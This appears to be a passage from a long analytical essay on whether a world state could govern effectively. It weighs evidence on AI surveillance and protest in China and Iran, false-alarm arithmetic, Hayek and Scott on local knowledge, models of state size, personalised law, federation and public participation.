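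An increase of one standard deviation in police AI reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather by a quarter, and AI combined with high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half. Cameras alone had no effect. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, also had no effect, so the result probably does not just reflect richer or better-run local governments. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer officers a year later and gave a larger share of the new recruits desk jobs.

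The estimate of a quarter is not very precise. In two of its four versions, it falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Although the weather was random, AI purchases were not, so places that bought more AI may also have differed in ways the economists did not measure. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their data end in 2020, so the study concerns software that recognised faces but could not interpret a conversation.

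*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper presented in August 2026, used computer vision to find surveillance cameras in 8.2 million street images from China and compared their positions with 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras by themselves discouraged protests only within about 200 metres, and some of those protests may have moved a few streets away. These results are correlations, but they fit the earlier finding, based on different data, that cameras matter mainly when software can identify the people they record.

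### The people who act on the alerts

China also employs large numbers of neighbourhood agents. Guo (2024) interviewed some of them for *Under Watchful Eyes* and found that many neighbourhoods score their agents out of ten each month. An agent loses one point for failing to visit people on a watch list, and two to five for letting residents' complaints turn into collective action. In Guo's statistical analysis, complaints were less likely to escalate into unrest where there were more agents, but not where there were more cameras. Unlike cameras, agents can promise discontented residents help or threaten them.

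Agents may also skip their rounds or invent their reports. The sociologist Han Zhang argues that the Chinese government has reduced this problem by monitoring the agents too. They carry phones that track their movements and have to upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Zhang's team analysed 51,611 procurement contracts and found that protests fell in cities that monitored their agents this way, according to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026). This monitoring is close to the monthly audit of every county that a Qing emperor had no means to conduct, although a photograph can show that an agent went to a door but not whether he reported honestly what he heard there.

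A world state could not gain this kind of control just by buying equipment. The interviewee in The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024), which discusses China's surveillance, expects Chinese hardware to help other authoritarian governments substantially but not to give them China's capability, which also depends on the Communist Party's organisation. A world ruler would have to build such an organisation on every continent, or replace its members with AI systems that can persuade and threaten people as well as watch them.

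### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI cannot reliably warn a ruler of opposition across a whole population. A predictive system gives each person a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which the police act. If the threshold is low, the police catch more real opponents but also harass many innocent people, who then have a reason to hate the government. If it is high, real opponents escape. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". They expect governments to alternate between the two errors, tightening control at sensitive moments and abruptly relaxing it after a backlash. Having people check each alert would reduce the mistakes, but the alerts would pile up and the government would lose the speed it wanted from AI.

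Sceptics think better AI will only shift the problem, not solve it. Real opponents are so rare that false alarms outnumber them. Citizens also adapt by using coded language, leaving their phones at home or talking in person, so a model trained on last month's behaviour is soon out of date. The data are unreliable too, because local officials hide incidents when ordered to deliver stability and exaggerate threats when ordered to be vigilant. The officials in Gansu who invented droughts had similar motives, but a ruler may trust a risk score more than a governor's letter because it looks more objective.

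Experimental evidence supports part of this. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang used Chinese censorship data to show that an AI censor becomes less accurate as repression increases, especially during political crises. Frightened people stop writing what they think, so the system has fewer examples to learn from, and Yang found that more data did not easily solve the problem. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the same weakness in systems that are otherwise good at scanning and blocking huge amounts of material in real time. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) adds that biased models can reinforce their own mistakes, and that dictatorships have far less of the open criticism that might expose those mistakes.

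Yang also found that the existence of the free world helps the censor's AI work better. A despotic world state would have no free countries outside it, so its stock of candid writing would get older every year. Its surveillance of opinion might therefore deteriorate in a way that China's has not.

This argument applies less to faces and movements, because repression makes opinions harder to read but does little to hide who attended a demonstration. Someone who praises the government in every message still cannot easily hide her face in the crowd or get there without passing a camera.

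### Henan, the White Paper protests and Iran

Anastasopoulos and Lian support their argument with three cases. During the pandemic, Chinese cities used phone apps that showed a green, yellow or red health code, and a red code could keep its holder out of public places. In 2022 several rural banks in Henan province stopped paying out deposits, and customers travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest. According to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*, the codes of 1,317 customers turned red, including those of 446 who were already in the city. After the national press took up the story, the authorities punished five officials.

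Two city officials in Henan chose the targets and ordered three others to carry out the decision, so the red codes were not statistical errors. Anastasopoulos and Lian nonetheless treat the episode partly as evidence of how brittle the system was. The tactic partly worked. Several thousand depositors gathered outside a branch of the central bank, but the political scientist Patricia Thornton reports that red codes kept many others off public transport and away from the protest. Henan illustrates the principal-agent problem, because local officials used a tool designed for an epidemic for their own purposes without permission, and the tool made their disobedience more powerful.

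The White Paper protests of November 2022 are better evidence for the dilemma. People in several Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions by holding up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to ban. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* notes that the movement had grown for months despite extensive surveillance. On 7 December the government announced its largest relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began. The economic cost of lockdowns also pushed it to relax them, and people were angrier about the lockdowns than about any predictive model, so the case shows little about where to set a threshold. It does show that the world's most elaborate surveillance system could fail to prevent a mass protest.

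One explanation is that the information did not exist. The Diplomat (2021) argues that neither rulers nor dissidents can know how many people must join a protest before it spreads by itself, and that China's government was no more able to find out than the governments of Eastern Europe were in 1989. Reading everyone's messages would not reveal who will join, because people have not yet decided and their decisions depend on what their neighbours do.

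After the protests of 2022, Iran's government began using cameras to detect women without headscarves. So many women disobeyed that the authorities hesitated to arrest them in large numbers and turned to warning texts, often with fines, according to the Stimson Center's *Resisting Iran's High-Tech War on Women*. Forbidden Stories (2026) reports that protesters hid their faces and tore down cameras during the much larger uprising of December 2025 and January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that millions marched in all 31 provinces.

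The government survived by killing protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian say the death toll may exceed 30,000. *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* (2026) reports estimates of about 12,000 to 20,000 by mid-January. One human rights news agency had confirmed 6,221 deaths by 28 January and was investigating another 17,091.

Surveillance was more useful to the government afterwards. Officials questioned people for hours about face matches and phone data, according to the Irish Times. In Manila Bulletin's *Iranian security use dragnet spanning entire country to arrest protesters* (2026), activists say the authorities used footage from street cameras, shop cameras and drones to follow protesters to their homes or workplaces. The human rights agency had recorded 42,324 arrests by 28 January.

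Iran was also a poor test of what AI can do. Holistic Resilience judged in *Policymaking and Institutional Mapping of “Surveillance and Interception” on Citizens* (2025) that the government still lacked the technical ability to use full facial recognition. But in both countries the police did much better at finding people who had already protested than at preventing the protests. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept this distinction, conceding that AI can confirm who a suspect is and objecting only to the claim that it can pick future rebels out of millions of ordinary citizens.

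### The arithmetic of false alarms

Their objection rests largely on the base rate, the share of a population that has the trait a surveillance system is looking for. In one of their examples, one person in 10,000 is a real threat and the system is 99% accurate, which can be read to mean that it flags 99% of real threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Country of 80 million | World of 8 billion |
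|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 8,000 | 800,000 |
| Real threats flagged | 7,920 | 792,000 |
| Innocent people flagged | 799,920 | 79,992,000 |
| Share of flagged people who are real threats | 1% | 1% |

The world state's eighty million innocent suspects are the same proportion of its population as the smaller country's. If each government has one front-line official for every 100 people, each official has about one suspect to check in either case. False alarms therefore don't limit the scale of government, since they depend on how rare the trait is and not on how many people the government watches.

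Base rates also differ greatly between offences. If one person in 20 cheats on their taxes, about 84% of the people flagged by the same 99% test are guilty. Ordinary law enforcement is therefore much easier than finding rebels. Large data centres are also few enough to inspect one by one.

Further tests can make up for a low base rate. Let p be the base rate, s the share of real threats that a test flags, f the share of innocent people it flags, and k the number of independent tests that someone has failed. The odds that this person is a real threat are

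odds = p/(1 − p) × (s/f)^k

A 99% test has an s/f of 99, so each further test multiplies the odds by 99. The results for the whole world are as follows.

| Tests failed | Real threats flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share who are real threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 792,000 | 79,992,000 | 1% |
| 2 | 784,080 | 799,920 | 49.5% |
| 3 | 776,239 | 7,999 | 99% |

With each added test, the government misses somewhat more threats, about 24,000 in all after three tests, but it harasses only one ten-thousandth as many innocent people as it would with one test. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. That is true if the test's accuracy stays at 99%. Better or additional evidence can greatly change the result, although some trade-off between missing threats and flagging innocent people will remain.

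### Whether the tests are independent

The table assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that an innocent person who fails one is no more likely than other innocent people to fail the next. If half the innocent people who fail the first test also fail the second, about 40 million of them would still be under suspicion, and fewer than 2% of the people flagged twice would be real threats.

Face matches and phone locations can easily both be misleading about the same person. A nurse who walks past a demonstration on her way home may appear on a camera, and her phone may connect to the same mast as the protesters' phones. Both records correctly place her there, but combining them adds no evidence about why she was there. The records themselves are sometimes wrong too. The Irish Times reports that people in Iran described misidentifications by both facial recognition and location data.

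Bank records, private messages and informants provide evidence that is more independent, because they concern different facts. Better AI would help most here. It could find in the nurse's messages that she had just finished a shift and clear her within seconds, which would take a detective an afternoon. However, if one model judges all the evidence, its biases affect every test. A model that wrongly treats a regional dialect as suspicious would misread a person's messages, calls and interview.

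The tests can also all miss the same person. An experienced organiser who leaves his phone at home, pays in cash and speaks only in person would probably pass all three, so the real system would miss more than 24,000 people, including some of the most capable.

Even with excellent evidence about people's opinions, a ruler could not reliably predict who would rebel, because many people dislike their government and very few ever rebel. If he avoided false alarms by treating everyone who disagrees with him as a threat, Amodei's list of dissenters would give him all the names he needed, but in an unpopular state it might contain a third of the population. He would then be in the position of the Iranian authorities, who knew which women were breaking the law but could not arrest them all.

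### Why a ruler might accept the errors

A ruler can deter people even if most of his suspects are innocent. With the single 99% test, 99% of the people flagged are innocent, but a rebel still has a 99% chance of being flagged and an obedient citizen only a 1% chance. Anastasopoulos and Lian worry that false alarms teach citizens that compliance does not guarantee safety. It doesn't, but it is still much safer than rebellion.

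The mistakes can also take up little police time. Another Beijing protester received a ten-minute phone call in which the officer told him there would be no second chance. About 8,400 officers, each working 1,600 hours a year, could make such a call to all 81 million people whom the test flags worldwide within a year. The man in the balaclava, who got a visit and a warning, said the experience had terrified him and predicted that people would "get off the streets". African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression* similarly argues that a system only has to identify enough organisers and activists to make the next protest feel traceable.

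A despot also may not find out about the errors. Bencherif describes how security services can treat an alert as proof that a person was planning something. If the protest does not happen, they can count this as a success, and nobody can show that the suspect would have stayed at home anyway.

The strategy has drawbacks that could become serious. Anastasopoulos and Lian call part of it a "panopticon bluff" because people obey when they believe the government sees more than it does. Citizens then pretend to be loyal, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, and the ruler no longer knows how many would turn against him if the fear wore off. Eighty million arrests would also leave almost every community in the world with a grievance, whereas the same number of warnings might cause little more than resentment.

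Surveillance with many false alarms is thus much more useful to a despot, who could send the same threatening text to everyone it flags, than to a government under law. A court should not convict anyone on a 1% chance of guilt, so a lawful world state could treat an alert only as a reason to investigate. Its officers would have to clear about 101 innocent people for every real threat they found.

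## One law for many different places

A government that can watch everyone still has to decide what laws they should live under. Rousseau's objection that one law cannot suit provinces with different customs and climates covers two problems. The first is that a central government may not know local conditions, and so may order farmers to plant rice before the rains arrive. The second is that people in different provinces may want different things, such as a day of rest on Friday or on Sunday. Better information would let the government correct the planting date, but people would still disagree about the day of rest.

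### Knowledge that stays local

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known account of the first problem in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argued against central economic planning. Hayek wrote that no single mind has all the information needed to find the best use of a society's resources. If one did, the task would be purely logical. Instead, each person knows a few things about a particular time and place, such as which machine is standing idle or who could do a job better. Hayek's examples include a shipper who earns a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half-empty.

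Hayek argued that people cannot pass this knowledge up to a central authority as statistics. To compile statistics, officials have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. The details also change daily. A factory keeps running because one supplier steps in as soon as another fails to deliver. Hayek concluded that decisions have to rest with the "man on the spot".

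He in turn needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices provide enough of that information. When tin becomes scarce its price rises, and thousands of firms use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi later used the term tacit knowledge for skills that people cannot fully put into words. A farmer who judges soil by its feel could not write down everything he notices, even for an official who wanted to read it.

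Hayek's argument counts against a world planner more than against a world government, which could leave production to markets as most states now do. But any government also makes rules about things that have no price, such as who may draw water from a shared river in a dry month, and making those rules takes local knowledge that no market supplies.

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott argued that governments have coped with their ignorance of a society by simplifying it until it is "legible", meaning that officials can understand it from a distance. Governments gave people fixed surnames, standardised weights and measures, and drew maps on which each plot had one owner, even where villagers had held overlapping rights to graze, glean and cut wood. Once courts and tax collectors relied on the map, the rights it left out began to disappear.

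Scott's leading example is German forestry. In the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony wanted a predictable income from timber, so they began to replace mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species, often Norway spruce. The first crop grew very well, but the second did much worse because clearing the undergrowth and dead wood had damaged the soil. The harm took about a century to become clear, and one estimate that Scott quotes puts the loss of production at 20 to 30%.

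The human disasters in Scott's book, such as the forced collectivisation of Soviet farms, required simplification combined with planners who had great confidence in their science, a state willing to use force, and a society too weak to resist. A despotic world state could easily meet the last two conditions.

### Whether AI could use local knowledge

Yuval Noah Harari argued in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) that AI might reverse the advantage that dispersed decision-making had in the twentieth century. Dictatorships at that time gathered more information in one place than they could process, but AI can analyse enormous amounts of information centrally and often works better when it has more.

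This is a good answer to Hayek's point about statistics. Officials lumped things together because no office could read a million separate descriptions. An AI system can read every farmer's account of his own fields, together with photographs and weather records, and keep the details. Scott's foresters wanted uniform woods partly because they were easy to count. A government with drones and image recognition could track each tree in a mixed forest, so legibility would no longer require simplification.

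An AI official in each district could also act on local details that never reached the capital. Hayek assumed that leaving decisions to people with local knowledge meant giving up central control. AI officials might let a ruler use local knowledge while still controlling the decisions.

But some knowledge doesn't exist until people have to make a choice. A manufacturer may not know how well he could manage with less tin until the price rises and he starts to experiment. If he had to report this in advance, he could only guess, and an AI planner would have to rely on millions of guesses like his.

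People also have reasons to keep what they know to themselves. A farmer with spare grain will reveal it to a buyer who offers a good price, but may hide it from an authority that would tax or seize it. Local officials distort their reports for similar reasons. An AI that is better at reading reports can catch some of these lies, but unlike a price, it doesn't reward people for being honest.

In 1800, nobody could have learned from data how a second crop of spruce would grow in the German forests, because nobody had yet grown one on a large scale. A model trained on the excellent first crop would probably have recommended more spruce. The mistake eventually became visible partly because other forests remained for comparison. A world government that applied its best current policy everywhere would lose such comparisons, however much information it collected.

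AI would therefore do most to reduce a central government's ignorance of conditions that are recorded and change slowly, such as soils, roads and rainfall. It would help much less with a new policy whose effects take decades to appear.

### A model of disagreement

Economists treat the size of a state as a trade-off. Larger states can spread the fixed costs of government over more taxpayers. *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries* (Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2004) reports that government spending tends to take a smaller share of national income in countries with more people, the reverse of what Rousseau expected. *The Economics of Political Borders* (Spolaore, 2012) points out that a single world government would be the most efficient arrangement if spreading these costs were the only effect of size. But everyone in a state has to share its legal system and official language, and a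 larger population will usually disagree more about them.

The standard model of this trade-off comes from Alesina and Spolaore (1997), in *On the Number and Size of Nations*. It places the world's people evenly along a line of length 1. A person's position represents both where they live and what kind of government they want, on the assumption that people who live near each other want similar things. The model uses four quantities:

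- N is the number of states.
- g is the benefit people get from a government located exactly where they are.
- a is the rate at which that benefit falls with distance, so someone at distance d gets g(1 − ad).
- k is the fixed cost of running one government, however many people it serves.

If N states divide the line equally, each covers a stretch of length 1/N and does best to put its government in the middle. The people at its borders are 1/(2N) away from the government, and the average distance is half of that, 1/(4N). Treating the world's population as 1, the average benefit minus the cost of all the governments is

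W = g − ga/(4N) − kN

An extra state brings government closer to people, which makes the second term smaller, but costs another k. The best number is the one at which these two effects balance. This happens when ga/(4N²) = k, or

N = √(ga/4k)

If ga is 100 and k is 1, the efficient number of states is √25, or 5. Halving the loss from distance, a, lowers that number to about 3.5, while halving the fixed cost, k, raises it to about 7. Cheaper administration can therefore favour smaller states, because people have less reason to share a government with others who want something different.

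People may not choose the efficient number of states. Citizens near a border pay the same taxes as everyone else in their state but get the least from its government, so they want smaller states. The number that suits them best, and that voting tends to produce in the model, is √(ga/2k). A ruler who keeps the surplus revenue prefers larger states. If he needs the support of only a fraction f of his people, he can satisfy those closest to the government and ignore the rest. Such rulers get the most revenue when there are √(f × ga/2k) states.

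| | Efficient number | Number under voting | Number for rulers who need 10% support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 5 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| Loss from distance halved | 3.5 | 5 | 1.6 |
| Fixed cost halved | 7.1 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Both halved | 5 | 7.1 | 2.2 |

If AI reduced both the loss from distance and the fixed cost by the same proportion, the best number of states would not change. With these figures and k still at 1, a single world state would be better than two only if the loss from distance fell by more than 92%, bringing ga below 8.

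### What AI would do to the two costs

AI could make physical distance matter less, since a good online service works as well in a remote village as in the capital. It would do much less about differences of opinion. Governments might try to reduce disagreement by making people more alike, and Spolaore notes that they have done this through schooling, propaganda and repression. A world state with powerful AI would have better tools for all three.

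AI would probably lower the fixed cost of government. A country of a million people needs its own tax office, courts and statistical service, and AI could let it run them with a small staff. A small state can avoid the enormous fixed cost of training an advanced model by buying access to one, but it would then depend on the supplier.

AI might have its largest effect on the fraction of people whose support a ruler needs, because it could replace many of the soldiers, clerks and tax collectors on whom rulers have always depended. In the example, rulers would prefer one world state to two if they needed the support of less than 4% of the population, so AI could make a world state more attractive to a despot. Under voting, however, the same cheap administration would push towards more states, since the people governed could find a world state less attractive.

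The model is very simple, and some of its conclusions change with its assumptions. Etro (2003), in *Globalization and Political Geography*, let each country choose how much to spend and found that states could also end up too large. Berg and Kim (2016), in *Equilibrium National Border and Its Stability*, assumed that a larger population leads to more or better public goods instead of lower taxes, and found that there could be too few or too many countries. They also cite the economists Friedman and Rose, who doubt that larger countries provide services such as defence more cheaply per person. If they are right, k matters less than Alesina and Spolaore supposed, and cheaper administration would do less to favour small states.

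### The growth in the number of states since 1945

Alesina and colleagues counted 76 independent countries in 1946 and 193 in 2002. More than half of the countries in the United Nations in 2005 had fewer people than Massachusetts, according to The Tufts Daily's *Glocal Economics* (2005). Between 1946 and 2002, jet aircraft, telephones and computers made it much easier to govern at a distance. If states had stayed small because larger ones were too hard to administer, they should have merged.

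This fits the prediction that cheaper administration favours smaller states, but it doesn't show that cheaper administration was the cause. In *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration*, Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg instead point to free trade, which lets a small country sell to the whole world and so makes a large home market less valuable. In support, they report that size does more for economic performance in countries that trade less. The nineteenth century fits their explanation less well, since trade also grew rapidly while Germany and Italy were unifying.

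Other changes happened at the same time. In *What's Happening to the Number and Size of Nations?* (E-International Relations), Alesina and Spolaore add that democracy made it harder to hold minorities in a state by force, and that alliances such as NATO made it cheaper for small countries to defend themselves. Many of the new states were former colonies, whose people had objected to foreign rule itself as well as to particular policies. Public spending also rose greatly over the twentieth century, but Etro argues that much of the increase went on health, education and social security, where larger states have less of an advantage because economies of scale are smaller and people disagree more.

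The number of states is also weak evidence of how hard it would be to administer the whole world. Alesina and colleagues think administrative costs limit only very large countries, and that differences in what people want are much more important. The median country in 2000 had about 6 million people, and countries that small must have stayed small for reasons other than administrative costs. Differences in what people want would be greatest in a world state, whether or not AI solved its administrative problems.

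### Different rules for different people

A state could also reduce the loss from distance by no longer giving everyone the same law. In *Personalized Law*, Ben-Shahar and Porat (2021) propose using data and algorithms to fit legal rules to individuals. Drivers now face the same speed limit whatever their skill, and rich and poor pay the same parking fines (University of Chicago Law School, *What If We Each Had Our Own Laws?*, 2022). Under the proposal, more skilled doctors would have to meet a higher standard of care, and the most vulnerable consumers would get stronger protection. In one of the book's examples, a driver gets a $97 parking ticket in the same neighbourhood where an acquaintance with a lower income had paid $39.

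The same method could fit laws to places. A world government could set building rules for each hillside according to its soil and earthquake risk, which no legislature could do by hand. This would address Rousseau's complaint about climate. It would do less to address disagreement, because people still wouldn't get to choose the rules that the system calculated were best for them.

Ben-Shahar and Porat claim that personalised rules serve the goals of any law better than uniform ones. Eidenmueller (2022), in *Why Personalized Law?*, doubts this and thinks the proposal fits best with utilitarianism, which judges laws by their effects on people's welfare. Personalised rules would not help a lawmaker who wants everyone to bear the same duty, for example.

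In *Law is Impersonal*, the legal scholar Timothy Endicott makes a more basic objection. He separates two things that Ben-Shahar and Porat call personalised law. The parking fine could come from a published rule that charges drivers in a higher income band two and a half times the basic amount. This is still a general law, just as an income tax is, even though people pay different amounts. Endicott does not object to better-fitted rules of this kind.

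The other version gives "to each their own law", and Endicott thinks it abolishes law. He imagines an algorithm that uses each person's spending to decide how much tax they can afford. It might be immune to bribery and might even be more accurate than an income tax. But taxpayers would have no reason for the amount except "the unregulated say-so of the machine", so nobody could hold the government responsible for it. In *The death of law?*, Endicott and Karen Yeung argue that governments should pursue the benefits of personalisation only within the rule of law.

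Much of the dispute is about a comparison with medicine. Ben-Shahar and Porat reason that if doctors do better by fitting treatment to the patient, lawmakers should do the same. Endicott answers that a doctor has no reason to want all patients on the same dose, but the purpose of a law is often uniformity, as with the rule about which side of the road to drive on. Levy adds that doctors work under professional duties to their patients and rules of evidence that legal systems lack. Ben-Shahar and Porat accept the driving example and agree that personalising some rights could damage democracy, so their position is closer to their critics' than their slogan suggests.

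AI could arguably make general rules less necessary, but the people it governs would still need to know in advance what the government could do to them. The University of Oxford's *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a lecture abstract, points out that people need rules partly because they remember little, show favouritism and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. Advanced AI systems do not share all these limits, so they have less reason to value the rule of law, but the people they govern would still have those limits.

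### When the law shifts continually

Montesquieu expected the law of a large empire to "shift continually", and AI would make such changes very easy. Whether the rules would still count as law depends on who changes them and whether the public can see the changes.

Suppose a world government publishes a rule that a district's land tax falls by 1% for every 1% that its rainfall is below average. Each district's tax changes every year under the same law, without a despot adjusting it. A farmer can work out what he owes and challenge a wrong bill in court. The rule works only if nobody tampers with the rain gauges.

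Suppose an AI system sets each district's tax from hundreds of signals, and the government retrains it every night. The taxes might fit local conditions better, but the government would be making a new rule every time it applied one, which is despotism in Kant's formal sense. A farmer who won his case on Monday could face a different rule on Tuesday.

Montesquieu was concerned with events that nobody foresaw, which published formulas cannot cover. After an unexpected flood, AI could draft an amendment to the law within an hour, but legislators would still need time to debate it, and somebody would need emergency powers in the meantime. A larger state would use such powers more often, as Montesquieu expected, though it could limit them to the affected district and let them expire after a few weeks.

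AI could do more to reduce the confusion that Rousseau expected from many laws in one state. A citizen with a good AI adviser could find out in seconds which laws apply to a house, a business or an inheritance in another province. A lawful state could then have many more rules than people could remember, as long as it published them.

But an adviser cannot settle a conflict between two laws. If one province divides an estate equally among the children and another leaves it all to the eldest, a family with members in both needs a rule to decide which law applies. Most European Union countries have agreed on such a rule, which works without AI or a single European law of inheritance. The law of the country where the dead person last lived usually governs the whole inheritance, unless that person chose the law of their own nationality.

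Detailed rules also give people reasons to behave in unhelpful ways. Ben-Shahar and Porat discuss the danger that people will pretend to have different characteristics or acquire fewer skills, as a doctor might if greater skill brought stricter duties. If rules differed from place to place, a company could move its registered address across a provincial boundary to pay less tax.

### Federation

The older answer to Rousseau is to let each province make most of its own laws. Montesquieu recommended a confederation of small republics. Cesare Beccaria, the Italian reformer, thought in 1764 that a republic that had grown too large could escape despotism only by dividing itself into a federation of smaller republics. He doubted that anyone but a dictator would have the power to divide it, and few dictators would want to.

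Federation deals with both ignorance and disagreement. Local legislators are more likely to know when the rains come, and a province that wants Friday as its day of rest can choose it. In terms of Alesina and Spolaore's model, a federation can set N separately for each function, with a single authority where sharing saves a great deal or where one region's actions harm another, and hundreds where people mainly disagree. Alesina and colleagues give fishing as an example of a function suited to a single authority, because European countries that each set their own policy would catch too many fish. They suggest that limits on global warming might justify decisions at world level. As AI makes courts and schools cheaper to run on a small scale, more of these services could move down to the provinces.

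Provinces can also learn from each other's mistakes, as foresters could from uncleared woods. According to an Independent Institute review of Alesina and Spolaore's work, governments have to compete for citizens and capital when countries are small and trade is free, which gives them a reason to improve their laws. A unitary world state would end this competition, but a federation would keep some of it if people could move freely between its members.

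Some disagreements would remain at the centre. Rich regions often resent paying for poor ones, and Spolaore argues that such payments can encourage the rich regions to leave. The gap between the richest and poorest regions is far larger across the world than within any existing country, so a world federation would have to choose between small transfers that would disappoint most of its citizens and large ones that would anger its richest members.

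The evidence on whether federations hold together is mixed. Regional self-government has helped some divided countries avoid violence, but many scholars think it made the break-up of Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union easier. In one of Spolaore's models, giving regions more power makes them less likely to leave only if they already have a great deal of it. A small concession by a centralised state can make them more likely to leave. Montesquieu thought the members of a confederation should have the same kind of government, preferably republican, but today's states have different kinds.

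A central government may also take back the powers it has granted. Spolaore describes how Italy promised self-government to the largely German-speaking province of Bolzano after separatist violence in the 1960s. A 1971 treaty with Austria backed the promise and allowed disputes to go to the International Court of Justice. A province of a world state would have no foreign country to turn to, so its protection would have to come from the federation's own courts and from the other members, who might fear losing their own powers next.

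AI would make that protection more important. Central governments have often left local matters alone because they knew too little to interfere, as London did when it let the governor of Ceylon act first. If AI gave the centre as much local knowledge as the provinces had, the centre could overrule them with more confidence, and would often be right about the facts. A federation could guard against this by letting each member hold its own records and run its own AI systems, so that the centre would have to ask for information and give a reason.

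## Public participation in a very large state

Having to give reasons restrains a government only if people read them and object to the bad ones. Fang thinks a world state would fail for lack of this scrutiny. In his reading of Kant, which other scholars dispute, such a state could solve every administrative problem and still become a despotism because its citizens had stopped paying attention.

### Why Kant relied on public criticism

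Fang begins with a problem Kant called the most difficult of all. People misuse their freedom, so they need a master to make them obey common laws, but any master is also human and needs a master too. Every government therefore tends towards despotism, whatever its size. A constitution doesn't remove this tendency, because a parliament may neglect to supervise ministers or may pass unjust laws itself.

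Kant's remedy was the public sphere, the open discussion in which citizens judge and criticise laws and rulers. A ruler who has seen the public oppose unjust measures will expect resistance to the next one. Kant therefore called freedom of speech "the sole palladium of the people's rights" (a palladium is a safeguard). He expected people to join in not out of virtue but partly from love of honour and partly from self-interest, as they learned how laws affected them.

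Fang argues that both motives would weaken in a world state. Citizens would live so far from those in power that many would ignore their decisions, and laws for the whole world would be so general that few people could see how the laws affected them. A few intellectuals might keep the discussion going, but a ruler could disregard them if they failed to rouse everyone else. Better technology would help rulers more than citizens, because citizens would lack the wish to take part.

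The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville thought people acquire public spirit by managing small matters close to home. Fang replies that local governments in Kant's state get all their power from the central government, so citizens who criticise their local government cannot stop abuses by the centre, and they become discouraged when they discover this. This reply is good for a unitary state but much weaker for a federation, where a member government with powers of its own can organise opposition to the centre.

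Other philosophers hope for a public that spans the world. Paul Formosa expects education and contact between peoples to produce a cosmopolitan outlook over time. Kant wrote that people everywhere had come to feel a violation of right in any one place, and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas took this as support for criticism by a global public. Fang answers that such feeling might help prevent wars between separate states, but that restraining a world government would take a far stronger public. Kant also warned in his lectures that a friend of all humanity spreads his affection so widely that he loses his attachment to any particular person.

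### Rousseau's arithmetic

A larger population can weaken a citizen's position, however near the capital is. In *The Social Contract*, Rousseau imagined a state of 10,000 citizens, each of whom has a ten-thousandth share of the sovereign authority but must obey all of its laws. If the population grows to 100,000, each citizen must still obey all the laws, but each vote has a tenth of the influence. He concluded that "the larger the State, the less the liberty". In a world state, a citizen's share would be one part in 8 billion.

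Rousseau also concluded that as people feel less connection with the laws, the government needs more force to make them obey. Officials with more force are more tempted to abuse it, so the people also need more power over the government. As a state grows, it therefore needs more public control, but each person can contribute less to that control.

His arithmetic says less about a world state than it seems to. Suppose a bad law would cost a citizen $1,000, and her efforts have a chance p of stopping it. If she cares only about her own money, she will act only when

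p × $1,000 > c

where c is the cost of her time. If p is one in 10,000, her efforts are worth ten cents to her. Self-interest of this narrow kind already gives out in a small town. A move from India's 1.4 billion people to the world's 8 billion would make p about six times smaller, but it was already far too small to matter. Indians who follow national politics must have other reasons, such as duty, anger or enjoyment of the argument.

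Concern for other people is one such reason, and it need not weaken as the electorate grows. In *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007), Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan pointed out that a voter's chance of deciding an election falls roughly in proportion to the size of the electorate, while the number of people who benefit from a good result rises in the same proportion. Suppose a better law is worth $10 to every citizen. In a country of 1 million, a vote with a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the matter has an expected benefit of $10. In a world of 8 billion, the chance is 8,000 times smaller, but the law helps 8,000 times as many people, so the expected benefit is still $10. The calculation assumes that the voter cares as much about a stranger on another continent as about a compatriot, which Kant doubted.

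### Evidence from municipalities

Fang supports his argument with McDonnell's review of research on local government. *Political alienation and council amalgamations* (McDonnell, 2019) had earlier presented a count of the findings.

| What the studies measured | Lower in larger municipalities | Higher in larger ones | No clear relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's belief that they are competent to take part | 6 | 0 | 0 |
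| People's belief that the authorities respond to them | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| Voting in municipal elections | 26 | 1 | 10 |
| Contacting elected officials | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Attending meetings | 4 | 0 | 3 |

The published review called the findings "unequivocal", though McDonnell added in a note that his methods cannot establish causes. People who choose to live in small places may simply be more sociable or more settled. Van Houwelingen's earlier overview of research (2017), which added turnout figures and interviews from the Netherlands, also found that participation seems to fall as municipalities grow.

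Larger size may partly make up for this by increasing political competition. *Municipal size and local democracy*, which covers more than 9,000 municipalities in 15 Latin American countries, reports a trade-off between participation and political competition. A mayor with strong rivals may have to behave well even if few residents attend meetings.

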